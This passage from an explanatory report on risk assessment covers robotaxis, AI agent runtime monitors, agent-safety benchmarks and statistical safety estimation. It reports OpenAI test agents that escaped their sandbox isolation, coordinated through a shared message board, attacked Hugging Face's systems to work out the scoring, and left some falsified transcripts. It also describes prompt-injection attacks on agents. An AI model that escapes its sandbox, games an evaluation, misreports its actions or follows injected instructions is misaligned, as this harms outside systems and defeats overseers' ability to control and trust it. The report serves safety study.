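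The blackout also disrupted mobile phone networks, and outside experts suspected that this kept some cars from reaching the remote staff. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its explanation. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considers both possibilities and adds a third, that the staff answered but the cars rejected every action the staff proposed. He also noticed in pictures from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

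Smith objects mainly to the definition of a fallback state, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. He has argued for years that the technical standard for automated driving should set a minimum requirement for it. Under that standard, a level 4 vehicle can bring itself to a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may depend on a person to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Waymo points to an independent audit that found its cars autonomous and its remote assistance consistent with industry practice.

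Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, was more worried about an earthquake, when hundreds of stationary cars could obstruct rescuers while phone networks are down. He recommended disaster drills with city officials, which would test how the fleet behaves when many cars have the same problem at once.

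Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional power failures so that they cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and it promised to revise its emergency plans with the city. With this information, the cars should send fewer requests to remote workers, which should shorten the queues, but those requests existed to catch mistakes. The effect on safety depends on how often a remote worker's answer prevented a wrong decision, which Waymo did not report in its account of the blackout.

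## Software agents in sandboxes and on live networks

A robotaxi can steer, accelerate, brake or ask for help, while a software agent built on a language model can, within its permissions, do almost anything a person could do by typing. It can search a company's files, write and run a program, send an email or pay for a flight. Its dangerous actions often look just like its ordinary ones, and some can't be undone, such as sharing a confidential file that a stranger then downloads.

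Developers usually test such agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from real systems. This lets them observe dangerous behaviour without suffering the consequences, but only if the sandbox is actually closed, which one at OpenAI was not in July 2026.

### Why the actions are hard to list

The language model only produces text. A program around it carries out any command in that text and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next command. An agent asked to correct a web page might list the files in a folder, open one, change a line, run a test and publish the corrected page.

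ACAS X chooses from a short list of advisories, and the planner on the Perseverance rover evaluates 1,694 paths. By comparison, a 20-token command from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. Most are nonsense, but a single valid command can start a program that performs thousands of further actions.

The consequences of a command are even harder to list because they depend on facts outside it. Deleting a folder is harmless if it holds temporary files but disastrous if it holds the only copy of a company's accounts. The agent may not have enough information to tell these cases apart, and a monitor limited to the same information may not either.

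Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each acceptable. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that exposes confidential data through three routine-looking operations: it finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link.

### Predicting the state after an action

DreamGuard is a runtime monitor that checks each action before the agent takes it. It receives the task, the history and the proposed action. It then lets the action pass, holds it because risk seems to be building, or blocks it as an immediate danger.

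The monitor summarizes the history as a fixed-length list of numbers and predicts how this summary would change if the agent carried out the action. It does not predict the exact text that a command will return. Lin and colleagues first trained it on recorded runs to predict a numerical representation of the next observation. They then trained it on runs with hazardous steps marked, so that the summary would retain information about danger.

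DreamGuard calculates two scores from the predicted state. The first rates whether the action would cause immediate harm, and the second rates whether the run is heading towards harm. The second score's training target is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 earlier than that.

The monitor averages the second score in two ways, over the last few steps and over a longer period in which older steps gradually lose weight. It then combines these averages, a and b, with the immediate score h. Apart from weights, the formula is

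S = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)(1 − b)

If h is 0.2, a is 0.3 and b is 0.4, S is 0.66. S is better read as a warning level than as a probability of harm. The formula gives the probability of at least one of three independent events, but a and b summarise the same series of scores. S also leaves out severity, because the training labels only mark whether a step is hazardous. DreamGuard blocks an action if h reaches one threshold and holds it if S reaches another. It sets both thresholds from safe runs, with the conformal method that FIPER uses for robot arms.

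Lin and colleagues trained the monitor and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up over several steps. They then tested it, with the same thresholds, on other SafetyDrift runs and on three collections that mostly contain immediate dangers, such as malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads.

| Test set | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms on safe runs | F1 |
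|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 74.9% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 82.1% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 82.9% |

The SafetyDrift test probably used only 27 unsafe runs and 27 safe ones, because all the detection and false-alarm rates that Lin and colleagues report for it, including those of rival methods, are multiples of 1/27. One false alarm in 27 safe runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 19%. The rates on ASSE-Security and Agent Security Bench may therefore be higher partly because the SafetyDrift rate was low by chance, but the 29.4% on AgentDojo is too high for that explanation.

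DreamGuard had the highest F1 on every set except AgentDojo, where two existing monitors scored higher. One of them, the general content filter Llama Guard 4, raised false alarms on 6.3% of the safe runs in AgentDojo but 77.8% of those in SafetyDrift. A developer who chose a monitor by its results on one set could easily pick one that does poorly on another.

These collections also contain far more unsafe runs than ordinary use probably would. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe and DreamGuard's rates on ASSE-Security still held, it would detect about eight of the ten unsafe runs in 10,000 and raise about 980 false alarms. A reviewer checking every alarm would see more than 120 harmless runs for each unsafe one.

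DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, on average 3.6 steps early, but in only 34.8% of those on ASSE-Security. An intervention at the hazardous step itself still prevents the harm, because the monitor acts before the command runs. Where the hazard begins is also not always clear. Two people who independently labelled the ASSE-Security runs chose the same step in 79.6% of cases.

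The monitor needs its summary of earlier steps to avoid frequent false alarms. In an experiment on ASSE-Security, the monitor without this summary detected every unsafe run but also flagged 73.7% of safe ones. The summary has a fixed length, so each check takes about 25 milliseconds even late in a long run. GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about each action, takes around six seconds per check. Over 200 actions, the checks add up to about five seconds for the monitor and more than 20 minutes for GuardAgent.

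Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard alongside a working agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on 100 tasks with imitation tools. Compared with using no monitor, DreamGuard raised the number of dangerous cases that ended safely from 9 to 35 out of 48, while the number of successful harmless tasks fell only from 49 to 47 out of 52. TS-Guard, a rival monitor, had 32 safe endings and the same 47 harmless successes. DreamGuard's setting for this test allowed false alarms on up to 60% of the safe calibration runs, but the small loss of harmless tasks suggests that this target did not predict its behavior in the new environment well.

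DreamGuard can stop an action but cannot propose a safer one. Stopping is a good fallback when an agent is about to send an email, but a worse one when it is halfway through moving a database, because customers who depend on the database may lose access until someone finishes the move.

### Tracking hidden sources of risk

An agent can also become more dangerous gradually, for example when its developer updates the model or adds poor data, even if no single action looks suspicious. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a model that tracks such lasting changes using only the agent's inputs and outputs.

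CENTRY models behaviour as depending on four hidden quantities. One describes the current interaction and changes quickly. The other three describe risk from the system's datasets, hardware and models, and change slowly. CENTRY predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the real one is, infers which hidden changes could explain the surprise, and updates its estimates before predicting again.

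The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that CENTRY gave to what happened. An interaction with a predicted probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7, and one with 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. A single high value may only mean that a user made an odd request. If high values continue for weeks, a lasting change is a more likely explanation.

In a simplified version, each hidden quantity keeps a fixed share of its deviation from one step to the next, apart from random changes. After ten steps, about 0.1% of a disturbance remains if the share is 0.5, and about 90% remains if it is 0.99. This difference helps CENTRY distinguish a temporary anomaly from a change in the system, but only if the real system has such clearly separate time scales.

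Unlike DreamGuard, CENTRY includes severity in its definition of risk. It splits the total risk into three parts and gives each a limit:

total risk ≈ dataset risk + hardware risk + model risk

When an estimate approaches or exceeds its limit, CENTRY changes how the system uses that component, for instance by restricting a model or its computing power. It does not choose or veto individual actions, so it could complement a monitor like DreamGuard but not replace it.

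The three parts are hard to tell apart. If an agent starts giving bad medical advice, the cause may be its data, its model or both, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which. They suggest training CENTRY on cases whose causes people have established through experiments or investigations. They also warn against adding CENTRY's own explanations to the training data before anyone has found evidence for them, since it would then be trained on its own mistakes.

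The paper proves a series of guarantees, including a simple one that shows where the difficulty lies. The true risk can exceed its limit in two ways, either with a rating that is also too high or with a rating that wrongly looks acceptable. Therefore

P(risk above limit) ≤ P(rating above limit) + P(risk above limit but rating acceptable)

If the two terms on the right are 3% and 2%, the true risk exceeds its limit at most 5% of the time. The proof is sound, but someone has to measure how often CENTRY misses a real danger, which is difficult in an open environment. Another theorem gives an upper limit on the time CENTRY needs to detect a lasting change, assuming it already knows the new conditions. Banerjee and Raju call such assumptions restrictive for arbitrary changes in the real world. They offer theorems and an illustrative example, but no experiment comparing the ratings with observed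 harm.

The three-part version also leaves out external tools, human oversight, the setting where people use the system, and interactions among AI systems. Banerjee and Raju describe it as a deliberately restricted first approximation that others can extend. The missing parts are among the most important for software agents, because the same model can be harmless with access to a calculator and dangerous with access to a company's payment system.

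### Unsafe behaviour in simulated workplaces

Two evaluation frameworks from 2026 measure how often agents behave unsafely in tests without real consequences. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,072 scenarios covering 16 kinds of failure, such as an agent drifting from its original goal or exceeding its authority. For each kind, people wrote seven scenarios and a language model wrote 100 more, of which the researchers kept 60 after a quality check.

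In one scenario, an agent handles building permits. A summary lists a building as having passed all its inspections, but the original records show that the fire-safety inspection has to be repeated. A simulated user mentions an approaching deadline and urges the agent to proceed. The agent opens the original records but still closes the case as complete.

Jia and colleagues tested twelve agents on every scenario twice, once after telling them they were trusted to work independently and once after warning them to stay within their permissions. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of episodes. Two Claude models stayed below 10%, while Llama 3.3 70B exceeded 80%. The warning lowered the rate for most models. It helped least when the danger came from misleading information or a long series of steps.

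These figures do not measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke failures and had the simulated user apply pressure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 expanded the set of scenarios, simulated the user and served as the main judge, so anything it tends to miss could affect all three roles. Three other models also judged the episodes, and most pairs of judges agreed more than 85% of the time.

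The researchers also counted how often agents used a tool the scenario had marked as unsafe. This count and the judges' verdicts agreed in only about 81% to 85% of episodes. In particular, when the failure was one of supervision and control, agents often behaved unsafely without using a forbidden tool. A list of forbidden actions would therefore miss some unsafe behavior, even in a simulation whose designers wrote the list.

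Jia and colleagues state that their simulation cannot fully reproduce ambiguous situations, unreliable tools, or the tension between finishing a task and staying safe. Unreliable tools can make it dangerous to retry a failed step, which is normally sensible. If a payment service processes an order but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay twice. The main test also limited each episode to four turns, which leaves little time for small errors to accumulate.

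The other framework, *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), tests how easily someone can manipulate an agent during everyday errands. It contains 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store services and online travel. In each task, false or malicious content reaches the agent through the user's request or through the agent's surroundings, memory, tool results or system instructions. In one case, an agent knows about a customer's allergy but orders an unsafe product because someone has manipulated the product data.

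Attacks on the seven agents succeeded between 25% and 60% of the time on average. The agents were generally most vulnerable when the attack content seemed to come from their own system. When Zheng and colleagues added the relevant safety rules to the agents' instructions in the delivery tasks, the success rate fell from 20.3% to 4.6% for attacks through user requests and from 11.1% to 4.4% for attacks through the surroundings. Attacks through tool results and system instructions still succeeded 45.3% and 43.4% of the time.

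More reasoning was not a reliable defence either. Zheng and colleagues compared four models with and without extended reasoning before acting. With reasoning, attacks through the system instructions succeeded more often against all four, by up to 42 percentage points. The models tended to justify the malicious instructions instead of questioning them.

The overall success rate depends on how attacks reach the agent. Based on the delivery results with the safety rules in place, about 9% of attacks would succeed if 90% came through user requests and 10% through tool results. If the shares were reversed, about 41% would succeed. Zheng and colleagues gave all five routes equal weight, which is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but a delivery company can learn little from the resulting average about its own risk.

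In the bow-tie calculation, such a rate would be only a barrier's failure probability, so the company would also need to know how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. An agent that falls for 40% of attacks poses little risk if only one task in a million includes an attack and a failure leads only to a cold meal. Zheng and colleagues add that their framework can reveal a danger only if the underlying simulation is complete and realistic enough to include it.

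### Environments that can be reset

Testers can collect large samples in simulations because they can restore the starting state after every run. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish such environments from "stateful" ones, which keep the effects of earlier actions. For example, someone analysing a program on their own computer can start again with a fresh copy, but a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords will respond differently to the next attempt, even if the agent repeats the same action.

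If 300 independent runs from the same starting state in a sandbox cause no harm, the true probability of harm per run is probably below 1%. Three hundred harmless actions on a live network don't support the same estimate, because each action may have changed the conditions for the next.

Testing actions separately can hide a danger. Suppose some data exists only in two backups, and an agent deletes old backups to save space. Deleting either backup is harmless while the other exists, so a test that restores both after each action would rate every deletion as safe. On a live system, deleting one after the other would destroy the data.

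A risk estimate can also become outdated when someone modifies the agent after the test. Wei and colleagues raised an agent's success on a set of cybersecurity tasks by more than 40% relative to its original level, using only eight hours of computing on one high-end processor.

Jia and colleagues propose moving from simulation to real use in stages. Testers would first add uncertainty and faulty tools to the simulator. They would then run the agents on real software in a sandbox, and finally let them do a limited amount of real work, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences. Each stage adds more of the conditions that simulation leaves out, but also makes mistakes harder to undo.

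### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Over several days, hundreds of them jointly attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to records of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The table lists conditions that a meaningful test depended on and compares them with what the researchers found.

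| Condition | Finding |
|---|---|
| Agents cannot communicate with each other | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |
| Agents can solve their tasks in the intended way | Some tasks were impossible |
| Agents attack only the programs assigned to them | About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| Transcripts show what the agents did | About 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsifications |

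The isolation failed because the agents shared an internal service whose design did not keep its users apart. ExploitGym accidentally included some impossible tasks, based on program weaknesses that did not allow an attack, because it is not always easy to determine whether a weakness does. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

Within hours of their first contact, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They did not simply submit them, because they assumed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never implemented such a check. The agents nevertheless spent days looking for ways around it, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

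An early account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, instead said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. The motive matters for predicting an agent's next action. A monitor that guarded only the solutions might have missed attempts to study or manipulate the scoring.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Like the Waymo car that detected flood water and drove into it, they had the relevant information but took the wrong action. Some also accepted a higher risk of failing their own task to gather information for the group. A model that assumes each agent pursues only its own score would not have predicted that choice.

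Communication between agents can also increase risk. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way to reach an outside system. If they are isolated, about two will succeed on average, without affecting the others. If they can communicate, there is an 86% chance that at least one will succeed and be able to tell all the others how. Testing agents one at a time would give the correct probability for a single isolated agent but badly underestimate the danger from the group. A fleet of robotaxis has a similar weakness when one faulty update reaches every car.

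If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the message board. More than half of those that used it joined the attack. The investigators analysed only agents that had used the board, so their data cannot be used to infer how the others would have behaved if they had found it.

A few agents coordinated much of the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and the agents that received these often passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment traceable to it. DreamGuard would assess each of these agents from its own history, where a small piece of research for another agent may look harmless even if it is part of an attack by hundreds of agents.

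The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. That left plenty of time for a warning, whereas a car's monitor has a few seconds. But the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, which was too much text to read themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, although they describe these agents as often unreliable.

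The findings have other limits. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant communication. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators state that they disclosed any other removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free computing services worth roughly $400,000. They also admit that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

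The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned corrections, so Wijk and colleagues provide independent evidence of what went wrong, but not of whether OpenAI's changes would prevent a recurrence. Closing one route between agents would not be enough to isolate them if they also share other services, so a new test would have to check that the agents are isolated before relying on that isolation.

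According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported similar cases in which agents left their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers, to find out what drove the behaviour and how training and working conditions contributed. To calculate a hazard rate from these records, companies would also have to count the hours agents spent in comparable tests without leaving their sandboxes.

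## How risk estimates are compared between environments, and why they fail to transfer

An hourly incident rate from one company's sandboxes may be far too low for another company whose agents can send emails or make payments. The same problem arises whenever someone applies a risk estimate outside the environment that produced it. Even among simulated aircraft encounters, ACAS Xa cut near collisions by 54% on one set and by 17% on another. To compare environments, researchers can deliberately change one, score how hard each one is, or use data from the old environment to estimate risk in the new one. Every method needs some information about the new environment, and estimates go wrong where that information is missing.

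### Controlled novelty

The US defence research agency DARPA funded SAIL-ON, the most systematic attempt to test agents on deliberately introduced surprises. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty* lists the programme's goals as quantifying novelty, building systems that react to it, and testing those systems. The programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020). Some teams altered the test environments, and others built agents that had to notice the changes and cope with them.

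Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023) explain in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* that a novelty in this programme violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world, even if nobody stated it. A working group sorted novelties into eight levels. The driving examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without a will of their own | A new kind of traffic cone |
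| 2. Agents | Things that act by choice | The first delivery robots on the pavement |
| 3. Actions | What other agents do | Drivers reversing along a motorway |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Traffic lights loaded on a lorry |
| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things at once | Lorries driving in a linked convoy |
| 6. Rules | Constraints on everything | A switch to driving on the left |
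| 7. Goals | What other agents want | Pranksters trying to trap robotaxis |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent directly caused | A storm that puts out the traffic lights |

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) formally defines each level. The working group intended the levels to be mutually exclusive, but a higher level isn't necessarily more dangerous. A blackout at level 8 may only delay a car, whereas an unlit barrier of an unknown type, at level 1, may kill someone. The teams therefore also rated novelties as easy, medium or hard to detect and handle.

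Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, distinguish absolute novelty, which an agent has never seen before, from contextual novelty, which is something familiar in an unexpected setting, such as a deer on a crowded city street. A detector that recognises deer perfectly will miss contextual novelty unless it also estimates how likely a deer is to appear there.

*NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, sets out the programme's main measures. For detection, evaluators record false alarms, the share of trials in which the agent correctly reports the novelty, and the delay before a correct report. For recovery, they record the agent's final success rate and the area under its success curve. If two agents return to an 80% success rate, one after five attempts and the other after fifty, the area shows which recovered faster.

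In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) set out to sort possible military surprises into categories of novelty that apply in any domain. They wanted to use the techniques from the programme's laboratory experiments to measure how well agents detect, characterise and cope with novelty in military environments.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes an agent that played Monopoly against three simple programs in trials of 100 games. An independent evaluator introduced a novelty in one game and kept it for the rest of the trial. The novelty labels appear to follow the hierarchy's division into new classes, attributes and representations.

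| Novelty | Detected | Agent's win rate | Best rival team's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
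| Representation, medium | 32% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent outperformed its rivals in ordinary Monopoly but did much worse than the best of them under hard class novelties, where its win rate was close to the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. Anyone who chose an agent by its results in the ordinary game would have picked the wrong one for those novelties.

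The agent's detection rate was also a poor guide to how well it recovered. It detected hard class novelties about as often as easy ones but won far fewer games with the hard ones. Under medium attribute novelties it won more often than in the ordinary game, so the change must have helped it. The robot arms in altered scenes also did not always do worse under unfamiliar conditions.

Evaluators can use such trials to see how an agent copes with a particular change, because they know exactly when the change happened and can repeat it. But the trials don't show how often such changes happen outside the test, and they include only novelties that someone thought of beforehand.

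Trouble may also come from a difference that nobody would think to test. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose developers had worked in a simulator where every change in the sensor readings reflected a real change in the surroundings. At sea, noise changed the readings even when nothing had happened. The software would report one discrepancy after another and could get stuck making new plans while the vehicle drifted off course. The developers solved this by grouping similar readings.

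Doctor and colleagues want a measure of an environment's complexity that would predict such problems before the vehicle enters the water. They separate complexity that exists without any agent, such as the number of possible states, from complexity that depends on the agent's goals and skills. They propose what to measure but do not provide a tested scale.

### The Dungeon Crawl challenge

A large game can surprise an agent many times without anyone designing each surprise for the test. *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin, 2023) proposes the game Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup as a test, in which a player searches about 100 levels of a dungeon for an orb. The game generates new levels each time, hides most of the map, contains more than 600 kinds of monster and makes death permanent.

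Amos-Binks and colleagues contrast the game Dungeon Crawl with home insurance, where the risks, such as fire and flood, are known and past claims show how often each occurs. A Dungeon Crawl player meets new dangers throughout the game and has to balance them against the old ones. In the long term, the agent divides its experience among 33 skills and decides which of 24 regions to enter. A bad decision may kill it only much later, for example when it enters a region full of poisonous monsters without protection. In the short term, it decides whether to fight, flee or use up a life-saving item. The agent may meet a rare situation only once, so Amos-Binks and colleagues recommend guarding against the worst outcomes even when it can't predict which will occur.

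The game is an open environment only for an agent that starts without a complete model of it. Its developers know every monster, and an agent that has played long enough may have met most of them. A fair comparison would therefore have to control for each agent's prior experience. Amos-Binks and colleagues report no results, so it remains unknown whether an agent that manages risk well in the dungeon would also do so elsewhere.

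### Scoring the environment

Researchers can also score unmodified environments for features that make them difficult. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) does this for tasks that METR uses to test software agents, giving a task one point for each of 16 "messiness" factors it has. These factors include surroundings that change while the agent does nothing, opponents that exploit its mistakes, and having no way to check an answer before submitting it. A task also gets a point for irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak human performer would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work.

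Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so Kwa and colleagues first predicted each agent's success from length alone:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Compared with the predictions, observed success rates were about eight percentage points lower for each additional point of messiness. If an agent's predicted success rate is 60% on a task of average messiness, it would be about 36% on an equally long task with three more points.

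This relationship is too loose to predict the result on a single task, because messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. It also covers a narrow range of scores, with an average of 3.2 and none above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending the line to a score of 12 would subtract about 71 percentage points from the 60%, giving a negative probability.

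Three people assigned the points, and every factor counts equally, although an irreversible mistake may matter far more than an unclear scoring rule. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose factors partly because they expected current models to struggle with them, which probably exaggerates the relationship between the scores and model performance. They expect adjustments based on these scores to work less well for much later models.

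Changing a task can affect people and agents differently. In one experiment, researchers took a task that required finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, which did not match the name of the report, and then guessed. If the roughly one hundred runs were split evenly between the two versions, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

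When researchers use human working time to measure difficulty, an environment can look easy or hard depending on whose time they measure. On a small set of METR's internal tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

Comparisons also depend on what counts as success. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents on 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. A comparison based on automatic tests alone would have overstated how well they did.

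METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work. Since May 2026, METR has also warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so it can't measure the strongest agents precisely even under these clean conditions.

The largest gap for risk assessment is that messiness scores, like the failure monitors for robot arms, predict success rather than harm. To compare risk using these scores, researchers would have to record the harm in each run and test whether the same factors predict it.

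### Counting exposure

A direct way to compare environments is to count harmful events in each one. This is difficult when there have been none. Suppose each trial independently causes harm with probability p. The probability of n harmless trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

To find an upper bound at 95% confidence, one looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting exp(−np) to 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0, and therefore

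p ≈ 3/n

If p were any higher, 300 harmless sandbox runs would be even less likely. This reasoning, known as the "rule of three", gives an upper bound on p of 3/300, or 1%.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to autonomous cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. An autonomous car would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

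Injuries are much more common than deaths, so about four million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human rate. But RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until many of them were on the road. Waymo's cars have now driven 271.3 million miles, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but they did so on public streets, where other people were already exposed to the risk.

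In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), the software researcher Derek Jones objects to the assumption of 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about five months. A large fleet could cover that distance before its software had changed much, but it would expose far more people to a dangerous fault in the meantime.

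In the exchange that Jones quotes, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defends the calculation but points out that it assumes the system and its use stay the same, which is normally wrong. He still finds it useful as a best case, because a claim that fails even under these assumptions must be too optimistic. In 1993, he and Bev Littlewood had asked how much a clean record should add to the confidence people already had. For an airliner with a target of one accident per billion hours, the limited operation before certification added almost nothing to that confidence.

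Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death and then receives new driving software. If nobody can show that the old miles still apply, the count starts again. After 20 million miles without a death on the new release, the upper bound is 15 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 14 times the human rate. The old record is still relevant because much of the software and most of the streets are the same, but the rule of three provides no way to decide how much weight to give it.

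Moving a fleet to another city causes the same problem. If the fleet has never driven in snow, n is zero for snowy roads, so the rule gives no bound for them. The total mileage still looks impressive because every mile counts equally, even though none were driven in snow.

### Re-weighting old tests

If testers know how the new environment differs, for example that it rains more often, they can weight each old result by the situation's share in the new environment divided by its share in the old one. Uesato and colleagues used such weights to correct for their deliberately dangerous tests. The next example uses them, with invented numbers, to adapt an estimate from a dry city to a rainy one.

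| Road | Encounters tested | Harmful | Harm rate | Share in old city | Share in new city | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90,000 | 9 | 0.01% | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Wet | 10,000 | 20 | 0.20% | 10% | 50% | 5 |

In the old city, 29 of 100,000 encounters caused harm, a rate of 0.029%. With the weights, the 9 dry cases count as 5 and the 20 wet ones as 100, so the estimate for the new city is 105 in 100,000, or 0.105%. The estimated risk is more than three times as high, and the testers can calculate it before the first car arrives.

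Now suppose that all the old tests took place on dry roads. The estimate for the new city becomes

0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × r

where r is the unknown harm rate on wet roads. Since r could be anything from 0 to 100%, the total could be anything from 0.005% to just over 50%. No weight can repair this, because the wet share of the old tests is zero and the formula would divide by it. A handful of wet tests would hardly help. Ten harmless ones leave an upper bound of about 26% for r.

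Even with 10,000 wet tests, the method works only if wet roads are equally dangerous in both cities. If the new city has cobbled streets that become slippery in the rain, the rate of 0.20% is too low there. Testers could treat wet cobbles as a separate situation, but only if they think of it and have tested the cars on them.

A theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, published in 2010, separates these sources of error. It concerns a rule h that sorts situations into two groups, such as dangerous and harmless:

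error in new environment ≤ error in old environment + ½d + λ

The distance d is based on how often two rules of the kind in use disagree in each environment. Half of d is the largest difference in that rate between the environments, across all pairs of such rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new error that a single rule of this kind could achieve. If the old error is 2%, half the distance is 10% and λ is 3%, the new error is at most 15%.

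Engineers can measure the old error from old tests. They can estimate d from camera images of the new environment without knowing which scenes led to harm. But they can't measure λ until they have outcomes from the new environment. Suppose smooth sand is always firm in one desert and always soft in another, and the two deserts look identical. Then d is zero, but λ is large because any rule that is right about smooth sand in one desert is wrong about it in the other. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images would not detect this difference.

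The theorem also concerns average error, which can be small even for a rule that misses every rare danger. A small average error doesn't guarantee calibration either, because the rule outputs labels instead of probabilities. The bound is often loose, so a high value doesn't prove that an estimator will fail in the new environment.

### Estimating the unseen

Even testers who can't describe the missing situations can estimate how often they will meet one. The method, known as Good–Turing estimation, goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It uses the number of kinds that testers have seen exactly once, N₁, among n encounters:

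P(next encounter is of a new kind) ≈ N₁/n

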